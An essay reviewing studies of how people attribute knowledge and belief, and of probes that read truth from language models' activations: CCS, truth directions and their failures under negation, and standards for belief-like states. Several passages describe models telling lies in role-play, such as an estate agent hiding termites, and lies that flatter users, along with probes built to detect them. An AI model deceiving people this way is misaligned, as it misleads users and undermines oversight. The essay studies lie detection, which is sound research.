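The most direct test of the two routes measures how long people take to judge what someone knows or believes. If people work out what someone knows from what she believes, they should judge belief at least as quickly as knowledge. Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, asked participants to read short stories and decide, as fast as they could, whether a sentence about each was true.

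In one story, Mira points her telescope at a bright dot, which is Neptune. In the true-belief version, she has followed her astronomy books and found the planet she was looking for. In the ignorance version, she has ignored the books and picked out dots that caught her eye. In the third version, she was looking for Mercury and misread the coordinates. The sentence was either "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" or "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune". The researchers compared response times only for correct answers.

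| Experiment | Participants | "Knows" | "Thinks" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | 2,814 ms | 2,991 ms | 177 ms |
| English, repeated | 501 | 2,486 ms | 2,546 ms | 60 ms |
| French | 150 | 2,565 ms | 2,730 ms | 164 ms |
| English, other verbs | 250 | 2,363 ms | 2,433 ms | 70 ms |

People judged knowledge faster than belief in every experiment. In English, "know that" is about one and a half times as common as "think that", which might have explained the difference. But people were also faster to judge knowledge in French, where the equivalent of "think that" is the more common phrase. The last experiment replaced "knows" with verbs such as "realizes", which also apply only to truths, and "thinks" with verbs such as "assumes". People were still slower with verbs like "assumes", although these were shorter and more common.

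In their 2021 review, Phillips and colleagues conclude from these timings that attributing knowledge cannot depend on first attributing belief, but the experiments support a narrower conclusion.

In the pooled English results, the gap was reliable in the true-belief and ignorance versions but not in the version where Mira is mistaken. The true-belief gap may come from the wording, since it sounds odd to say that Mira "thinks" she is looking at Neptune when she plainly knows it. Another 537 people rated how natural the sentences sounded, and the true-belief gap was no longer significant after controlling for their ratings.

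The gap remained after this correction when the other two versions were combined. In both of those versions, though, the right answer is "false" whether the sentence says "knows" or "thinks", so the secure finding is that people are quicker to deny knowledge than to deny belief. A reader can deny that Mira knows by noticing that she never opened her book, without deciding what she thinks. The finding leaves open whether people consider belief when they judge that someone does know.

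Other studies in the review do concern granting knowledge. John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter had people read simple stories and judge whether the agent knew something, whether it was true, whether she thought it was true, whether she had good evidence for it and whether she should base a decision on it. Judgements that it was true and that she should act on it best predicted judgements that she knew it. Judgements about what she thought did not predict them once the analysis accounted for the other answers. This result fits the direct route better than the timings do, although a correlation among answers is only indirect evidence about the order in which people reach them.

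### Does the order matter?

Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, accepts that people find knowledge easier to recognise than belief, but she thinks that the four features fail to explain why. Belief shares two of them: other people can have true beliefs that you lack, and beliefs are not tied to one of the senses. Another feature, that knowledge is more than true belief, leaves open what else knowledge requires. She proposes that knowing is a basic mental state that one can be in only towards truths, and that belief is a looser version without that restriction. On this view, recognising that someone knows where a peg is tells you directly where it is. To recognise that someone has a true belief about its location, you have to work out separately where they think it is and where it actually is.

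Nagel also keeps step 3, the claim that whoever knows something believes it. On her account, when people say that Kate knows the date but doesn't believe it, they have recognised her knowledge, which is easy, but failed to recognise her belief, which is harder, so they are wrong to deny that she believes it. The logic of this reply, at least, seems right to me. A child can see that a shape is a square without first deciding that it is a rectangle, but it is still a rectangle. Similarly, step 3 may be true even if nobody checks for belief before saying "she knows".

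Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, doubt that children understand knowledge in the full sense before they understand belief. If Eve sees Clark Kent enter a house but doesn't know that he is Superman, she knows that Clark Kent is inside but not that Superman is. Children begin to grasp this at around four, when they also begin to pass false-belief tests. Rakoczy and Proft therefore think that younger children and other primates track only who has witnessed what, and that the mature concept of knowledge develops together with the concept of belief. They predict that adults will no longer judge knowledge faster than belief when the answer depends on how the person identifies something.

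Mira's story looks like a question of that sort. In the ignorance version, she sees Neptune without recognizing it as Neptune, and participants have to notice this to answer correctly. That version also produced the largest gap in the pooled English results. The story counts against Rakoczy and Proft's claim that the timing experiments avoided such cases, though one story out of twelve cannot refute the prediction.

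Another commentary, *Do knowledge attributions involve metarepresentation just like belief attributions do?* (2021), raises the possibility that people may attribute knowledge without attributing a mental state at all. An observer might register only that someone was present when the food moved. Phillips and his co-authors reply in *Actual Knowledge* (2021) that to represent someone as knowing is to represent her mind as related to the actual world. They use this to explain why people cannot attribute knowledge of falsehoods and why knowledge is useful for learning from others. The reply clarifies their positive account and brings it closer to that of Nagel, who also explains the usefulness of knowledge by its tie to the truth.

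### Sounding sure

A large experiment on everyday judgements seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender and political affiliation, whether a man called Steve "knows" two scientific claims, one about an astrophysical phenomenon called Galactic Pulse and one about nitrous oxide and climate change. Each participant read 16 descriptions drawn at random from 96. The descriptions varied in whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident or uncertain about it, how good his grounds were, and whether he was open-minded. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate each attribute's average effect on the answers across all combinations of the others.

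The researchers had preregistered the prediction that truth, belief and justification would all matter. The share of people who said that Steve knows fell by 42 percentage points when he was uncertain and rose by 18 when the claim was true. His justification mattered little. Replacing several high-quality studies with something weaker, or with the opinions of his friends, lowered the share by at most 9 points in the astrophysics stories and had no statistically significant effect in the climate stories. His open-mindedness made no difference.

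When Steve was confident, about half of the participants said he knew a claim that the description said was false. When he was uncertain, only 31 per cent said he knew a true claim for which he had strong scientific evidence. People in earlier studies attributed knowledge of false claims far less often. Some participants may have answered from Steve's point of view.

The descriptions that were meant to vary belief varied confidence, and someone who is uncertain about Galactic Pulse may still think that it probably exists. The result therefore shows that people respond to how sure someone is. It doesn't show that they check first for belief, meaning a state that represents the claim and guides what the person does. Kate was also unsure, but most people still said that she knew the date. She got it right in the exam, whereas nobody sees Steve answer a question. Perhaps people go by success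 when they can see it and by confidence otherwise. An experiment that varied both would test this.

Language models answer many questions correctly and often sound sure of themselves. If people judge models as they judged Steve, they will be more likely to say a model "knows" something when it sounds confident, even if its answer is wrong. Developers can change a model's tone through finetuning.

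What people say in a survey may also differ from what they do elsewhere. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries that tested whether people set a higher standard for saying someone knows something when a mistake would have serious consequences. Higher stakes made no detectable difference when participants judged a person whose evidence was fixed, but they did when participants said how much evidence she would need to gather. The paper concludes that people's beliefs about when to attribute knowledge differ significantly from their practice.

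### When the candidate is a machine

People use "knew" for machines as well as humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found no significant difference in how apt people judged the word to be for a human, a company and a robot. Few people suppose that a company has a brain or any single inner state that represents what it knows, so they may use the word without attributing such a state. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) points out that someone can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it really has one, and that few experiments on human-robot interaction ask people directly whether robots have minds. So an observer who says that a model believes something may just be using a convenient way to describe its behaviour.

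In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would each require of a language model. They count a model as believing a proposition if it gives that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives, for example 1603 compared with other years.

| Definition | A model knows p if |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that rules p out |
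| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and the model or its inference to p is partly interpretable |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of its belief |
| Prediction | the model probably meets the true-belief definition for p and for the relevant propositions that believing p brings with it |

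Four of the five definitions mention belief, so an expert who applied one of them carefully would have to check for it. But belief here means only relative confidence, much like the credence that Hofweber and colleagues compute from a model's replies, and a model with almost any internal structure could have it. The remaining definition requires no separate belief. On its most extreme reading, a model's knowledge bank contains whatever the model outputs, so the model knows anything it asserts. Fierro and colleagues find it more interesting to suppose that models might have distinct components for knowledge, but they knew of nobody who had identified any.

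The true-belief definition is too strict for people, let alone models. Under it, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic must also believe every theorem that follows from them, including unproved ones. The prediction definition is more reasonable because it covers only relevant consequences and allows some failures. For instance, if researchers edit a model to place the footballer Lionel Messi at a different club, they can check whether its answers about his league and country of residence also change.

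Much of the research that Fierro and colleagues review used a far weaker standard for knowledge. In a widely used test, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". The same model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg". A researcher who reports that a model "knows" the capital based on one completion has not checked whether the model is consistent or whether it correctly infers what follows from the fact.

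Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge, and respondents disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about models comes from the different definitions. If so, two experts could agree about everything a model does and everything inside it, but disagree about whether it knows the capital of Germany.

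In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that language models have their own kind of knowledge. They call it "instrumental knowledge", and a model gains it by using next-word generation as an instrument. They call the knowledge humans have "worldly knowledge", and ask how far a model's instrumental knowledge might come to include the structured models of the world that cognitive scientists attribute to people. On this proposal, the Elizabeth answers could justify saying that a model has instrumental knowledge, while leaving open how much it represents about queens, deaths and dates.

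Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson rejected even this proposal in *LLMs Don't Know Anything* (2024). They objected that it treats language models as agents when they are only models, and that it suggests a system could gain causal understanding merely by being able to predict. The Othello experiments count somewhat against a sweeping version of the second objection, since a network trained only to predict moves came to represent the board and use that representation. But representing a board position is much less than understanding what causes what, so the experiments don't settle the matter. Both sides could accept all the model's correct answers about Elizabeth and still disagree about whether it knows anything.

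The question for the five-step argument is how much an observer's remark "it knows" should raise confidence that a model has a belief. That depends on how much more likely she is to make the remark if the model has the belief than if it doesn't. Suppose she would say it of 90 per cent of models that answer well and have the belief, and of 80 per cent of models that answer equally well without it. Hearing the remark should then raise someone's confidence that the model has the belief only from 50 to about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but if observers judge mainly by right answers and a confident manner, the two percentages will be close together. The answers may be evidence of belief, but anyone who has already seen them learns little more from hearing that the model knows.

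## Classifiers that read true and false from a model's activations

Researchers can investigate what a model takes to be true by looking at its activations instead of its answers. The simplest method is to show the model many true and false statements, record its activations for each, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe then correctly sorts statements about new topics, the activations carry information about which statements are true, but it is harder to tell whether that information reflects the model's own view.

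### Two early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected models to carry information about whether a statement is true because it would help them predict text. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets. They also explained how a model might write a sentence that it could afterwards recognise as false. A model cannot take back a token, so once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. GPT-4 finished this sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, although it is the second largest.

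Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They generated most of these from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with a number from another row makes it false. They then trained a probe, a small neural network that took the activations of one layer as input, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic.

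About half of the statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. On OPT-6.7b, the probe's accuracy at the best layer averaged 71 per cent, ranging from 61 per cent for statements about animals to 81 per cent for statements about cities. On Llama 2 7B, the average reached 83 per cent. A similar classifier that read the outputs of BERT, an older language model, was 54 per cent accurate. Azaria and Mitchell described their method as extracting the model's "internal belief".

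This kind of training needs labels, and people can supply labels only where they know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes a question such as "Did Elizabeth I die in 1603?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The model processes both versions, and a probe gives each a score p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

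loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two scores sum to one. With this term alone, the probe could score every answer 0.5 without penalty. The second term penalizes low confidence and is small only when at least one score is close to zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

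The most obvious difference between the two versions is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To stop the probe from relying on this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions. Swapping true and false throughout the probe's outputs does not change the loss, so they reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which means a CCS probe cannot score below 50 per cent.

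Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for a probe trained with labels. In one test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions to encourage further wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80 to 71 per cent, while the CCS probe stayed at about 83 per cent. This result is consistent with the probe reading something more stable than the model's answers.

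### What the word "not" did to the probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30b, a larger model. Azaria and Mitchell's probe again did well on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Anyone who has a view about whether the earth orbits the sun also has a view about the negated statement, so a probe that reads the model's beliefs should work on both versions.

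| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, probe trained without negations | Negated facts, probe also trained on negated company statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

A score of 37 per cent on negated sentences is more informative than 50 per cent, which is roughly what a probe would get if its signal had nothing to do with their truth. A probe that scores clearly lower is presumably detecting something that goes with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. For example, it might be detecting the association between the earth, the sun and orbiting, which is present whether or not the sentence contains "not".

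CCS did no better, with an accuracy of 50 to 57 per cent on simple sentences and their negations, although its loss was close to zero. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the averages had not removed the signal from that word. The kind of model may be part of the reason. Burns and colleagues got only 62 per cent on GPT-J, the one model in their study that, like LLaMA, only predicts the next token from the text before it.

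CCS has a deeper problem that better normalisation would not remove. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 for questions that mention England and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two scores always sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe achieves a perfect loss even though it only tracks whether a question mentions England.

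The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50 per cent accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

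A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting whether the review was positive. In a model finetuned to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general position without giving her answer to each question, and nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted her opinion on the questions where that position affected her answer.

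The activations did contain information about the reviews, because the positive and negative reviews formed visible subgroups within each of Alice's opinions. But this information was hard to pick out without labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair CCS, explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, that second difference was often something other than knowledge.

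### A direction for truth

Researchers who went back to labels had more success. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements that were uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They first looked for where a model might register whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and then the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Next, they repeated the Chicago run, replacing its activations with those from the Toronto run at one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing the activations on the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect. By that point the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet begun its answer.

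They then averaged these activations over the true statements and subtracted the average over the false ones. The result is a truth direction, and a statement's score is how far its activations lie along it. This probe is simpler than a neural network, so it is less able to learn facts of its own.

Truth directions carried over between very different topics. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and on matching statements with "smaller", were more than 95 per cent accurate on the meanings of Spanish words, in both the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. The wording of the statements does not explain this transfer. In a re-check, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on the wording of the same comparisons was 49 per cent accurate on the Spanish words, compared with 97 per cent for the published probes.

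In the same re-check, the probes' accuracy also depended heavily on the training statements. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements classified 7 per cent of the "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13-billion-weight model and 55 per cent in the larger model. Marks and Tegmark had seen this reversal in plots of the activations, and got better results by training on statements together with their opposites.

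A direction like this might reflect only the probability the model assigns to a text. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained more probes on text that was unrelated to facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well where likely statements tend to be true, as with the Spanish meanings. They did worse than chance on negated statements, where likely statements tend to be false. For example, "France" is the country to which the model assigns the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in". The truth directions must therefore capture something beyond likelihood.

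Marks and Tegmark also tried to steer the model by adding the truth direction to its activations for a false statement about Spanish. They measured how far this moved the model towards calling the statement true. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model becomes as confident in the false statement as it is in true ones. A direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-weight model. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, gave a direction that classified the Spanish statements about as well but scored only 0.33 for steering. A probe can therefore classify statements accurately using a direction that has little influence on the model.

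In the steering experiments, however, the direction trained on likely and unlikely words scored 0.70, even though it was generally poor at classifying statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer. Until someone explains it, steering a model's answer from FALSE to TRUE with a direction is weak evidence that the direction represents truth.

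### Why negation reversed the answers

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures under negation by splitting the truth signal into two directions. The general direction, g, points from false to true for every statement. The other direction, s, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from an average for the topic, the activations are then approximately

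τg + τqs.

A true affirmative statement, such as "Elizabeth I died in 1603", shifts the activations by g + s. A true negated one, such as "Elizabeth I did not die in 1601", shifts them by g − s. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements has no way to tell g and s apart, so it points along g + s. The score it gives to a true negated statement is

(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|².

If g has length 1 and s has length 1.5, the score is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. It should be positive, but because it is negative, the probe classifies the statement as false. The table gives the scores for all four kinds of statement, also assuming that g and s are perpendicular.

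| Statement | Shift | Score along g + s | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | g + s | 3.25 | 1 |
| False affirmative | −g − s | −3.25 | −1 |
| True negated | g − s | −1.25 | 1 |
| False negated | −g + s | 1.25 | −1 |

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this. The s term then cancels out, so the average true statement lies at g and the average false one at −g. The difference between these averages points along g, which gives every kind of statement the right sign.

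The lengths 1 and 1.5 are only illustrative. If g and s were equally long, true negated statements would score zero, and the probe would do no better than chance on negated statements. That is closer to what Bürger and colleagues saw in the middle layer they studied in Llama 3 8B, where true and false negated statements overlapped along the affirmative direction.

The balance between the two directions also seems to change as a model processes a statement. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one that does so for their negations. These directions are at right angles in later layers and line up in layers after that. In terms of the formula, s is longer than g at first, then equal in length, then shorter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar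 pattern. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly all false negated statements above the true ones, and they handled negation well only in the middle layers. A probe can therefore be highly accurate on the kind of statement it was trained on and still fail on negated ones.

The formula may also help explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes improved so little when 550 negated company statements were added to the training data. The other 16,000 or so statements were nearly all affirmative, so the negated ones made up roughly 3 per cent. With the lengths used above, the difference between the averages would still give a true negated statement a score of about −1.1. This is only a rough guide, because the probes were small neural networks, which can treat negated sentences differently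 from affirmative ones. The extra training did bring them slightly above chance.

### How far the general direction carries

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses g and corrects for whether a statement is negated. It was 94 per cent accurate on topics left out of training. Logistic regression was just as accurate on those topics when it was also trained on both negated and non-negated statements. Although the training statements were all simple English sentences, g also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations. Similar pairs of directions appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

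One of these was the base version of Llama 3 8B, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that base models have no beliefs. If they are right, the general direction can exist in a model that believes nothing.

In the hardest test, Llama 3 8B played roles in which it sometimes had a reason to lie. In one, it was an estate agent with a sales target who was selling a house with hidden termites to a buyer who asked about bugs. Bürger and colleagues sorted the replies by hand and kept the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths. Their classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, got 94 per cent of these right. Logistic regression got 79 per cent and CCS 73 per cent. This is impressive for such a simple method, though about a hundred replies from one small model are not much evidence about lying in general.

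They also caution that other kinds of statement might reveal more than two truth directions, though these two capture most of the difference between true and false statements in their data. When they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained only on statements about cities might therefore have relied partly on cues that are unrelated to truth in other topics.

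A harsher test is to rewrite the statements themselves. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies several kinds of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's, to transformed versions of true and false statements, and concludes that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance". For Azaria and Mitchell's probe, it chooses the layer that works best for the original statements and uses it for the transformed ones too. Some of the brittleness may come from this choice, since generalisation can vary greatly between layers. But anyone using the probe in practice would also have to fix a layer in advance, so the result is still a reason to doubt its reliability on transformed statements.

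Researchers already use the general direction for measurement. *Social Priors* (2026), for example, fits it once on Qwen3-32B and then applies it to claims finetuned into copies of that model. How to interpret these measurements depends on what the direction represents.

### Decodable truth and the model's own view

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices using his uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses the advice and does very well. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and the uncle buys shares according to his own. Similarly, researchers train a probe to match their labels using whatever information in the activations helps. To find out whether the probe's output is also the model's view, they have to examine how the model uses that information, because the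 probe's accuracy alone does not show this.

The estate agent example raises a related problem. The house and its termites exist only in the story, yet a classifier trained on facts about the real world could tell the lies from the honest replies. It may be detecting whether a statement is true according to the prompt, or whether a reply conflicts with what came before it. Either would be useful for catching lies. But a model can work out what is true in a story it was asked to continue, or what Alice thinks of a film, without necessarily holding that view itself. Farquhar and colleagues expect that later label-free methods will also confuse a model's knowledge with that of a character it is simulating.

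Even for plain facts, the labels track other things besides truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements cannot distinguish what is true from what is widely believed, or from what educated people believe. Negation doesn't help to separate these, because anyone who accepts that Elizabeth died in 1603 will also accept that she did not die in 1601. A direction for "widely believed" would therefore keep its sign under negation. It would also generalize from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words, and to statements in German.

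Azaria and Mitchell's reason for expecting a model to represent truth equally supports the alternative that it represents what writers accept as true. A writer who mentions the idea that the sun orbits the earth will call it a misconception only if they think it is one. Predicting the next token therefore requires information about what writers accept, which matches the facts only as far as the writers are right.

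Researchers can use common misconceptions to test whether a probe only detects what is widely believed. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not clearly true. A probe that classified such statements correctly would not just be detecting popular belief. It might still be detecting what a reliable text would say, because researchers get their labels from reliable texts. To separate that from truth, they would need statements that reliable texts get wrong or do not mention, and nobody has labels for most of those.

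## Four standards for a belief-like representation

A very accurate probe may still detect something other than what the model takes to be true, such as what the writers of reliable texts accept. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and that the model combines with other information to work out what to write. To count as belief-like, the tag should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it as it would use a belief. Each standard comes in degrees, and the better a tag does on all four, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

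Herrmann and Levinstein want the state to function as a belief inside the model, and they also want researchers to be able to find and interpret it. A state that functioned perfectly as a belief would still fail their standards if nobody could measure it. So a failure may be partly due to the limits of researchers' measurement methods.

### Accuracy and coherence

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The year of Elizabeth's death is a suitable question. Whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct is not, because nobody can supply an agreed label. If the readings are degrees of confidence, researchers can use a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. For a reading x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false. A reading of 0.9 costs 0.01 for "Elizabeth I died in 1603"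 and 0.81 for "Elizabeth I died in 1601". The rule is strictly proper because someone whose real confidence is c expects a penalty of

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x²,

which is smallest when x = c, so she does best by reporting her real confidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a standard because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs so well. If a state were usually wrong and its errors didn't affect the model's performance, something else would have to be producing the good answers. One could object that a believer can be thoroughly misled. For example, a model trained only on false history would have beliefs that are wrong but reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that one could require beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where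 one interprets remarks about rain before remarks about monetary policy. This is a good reason to test accuracy first, but less clearly a reason to make accuracy part of the definition of a belief-like state.

Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with one another. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Elizabeth I died in 1603" and 0.4 to "Elizabeth I did not die in 1603". The probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1, but these sum to 1.3. The first reading implies that the model's confidence in the date is 0.9, the second implies that it is 0.6, and we can't tell which is right. Sentences with the same meaning should also get the same reading, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The readings should be consistent for compound sentences too, so "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should not get a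 higher probability than either of its halves. A state that failed these tests would be responding to the wording of sentences rather than their meaning, as the early probes did when the word "not" reversed their answers.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. However, as the trouble with CCS showed, properties other than truth can pass such a test. For example, truth in an imaginary world where Elizabeth I lived until 1610 would pass, because the statements true in that world don't contradict each other. The accuracy standard rules out this property, but neither standard rules out the property of being accepted by the scientific community.

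People are not perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect models to be. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence when it applied a formal theory of probability to models' internal representations. It proposes using the theory as a reference and measuring how far a representation departs from it.

### Uniformity and use

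Uniformity requires that one way of reading truth from the model's internal state work for every subject. Suppose a model's activations moved in one direction for true statements about cities and in the opposite direction for true statements about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein would count these as two codes, and they say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. The model might track the truth very well in both subjects, but a researcher who had labels only for cities would misread every statement about plants.

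The uniformity standard is mainly practical, since it lets researchers read a model's view on questions they can't answer themselves. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the researchers' tools. If a model evaluates simple sentences in its middle layers and compound ones in later layers, a method that checks the right layers for each could still be uniform. Of the four standards, uniformity seems the least connected with belief itself, because we say that a person has beliefs about different subjects without asking whether her brain stores them all in the same way.

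The use standard requires the model to draw on the state in a role appropriate for belief when it produces its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a prompt describes someone who is leaving the house in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. A probe could also find a state that the model doesn't use, but that state would make no difference to what the model writes.

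Belief is harder to test in this way than grammar, where steering a subject from plural to singular should change the verb. The effect of changing a belief has no simple prediction, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. Having more true beliefs helps both a model that aims to be honest and one that aims to deceive, but the two will write opposite things.

Herrmann and Levinstein do not make the capacity for error a separate standard, because a tag for truth can always be applied to a false sentence. But this reasoning assumes that the tag is for truth. If it is instead for what most people accept, applying it to a popular falsehood is not an error.

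### An experiment with all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (July 2026), Mendozza and Søgaard reported a test of all four standards. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads in language models. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each token carries through the model and to which every layer adds its results. An attention head is a small component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many heads, so a signal in one head is much more precisely located than a signal in the residual stream.

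| Standard | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well probes separate true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliably changes later behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

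A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the statements are true, so that statements scored 0.8 are true about 80 per cent of the time. The probes were also controlled, to guard against a probe that learns the answers itself. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), a study of how models represent other people's beliefs, trained extra probes on randomly shuffled labels as a control, and these did no better than chance. If they had succeeded, the success of the ordinary probes would have shown little about the model.

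Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have propositional attitudes, such as believing or hoping that something is so. One of these accounts is minimal functionalism, a form of the view that a state is defined by the role it plays. The results support belief-like representations better than accuracy alone could. But the weakest result is for coherence, where earlier probes also failed. The same state has to meet all the standards, so an accurate direction in one head and a uniform direction elsewhere would not together amount to a belief.

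The finding about diverse training data fits *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths and on several kinds of lying. Most probes worked well across domains but failed on lies that flatter the user and on lies told where the situation calls for a false answer. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a general direction exists, though training on one domain may not find it. This satisfies uniformity as Herrmann and Levinstein define it, but they wanted uniformity so that probes could be used in domains where researchers have no labels. A direction that can be found only by labelling examples from every domain is not much help for that.

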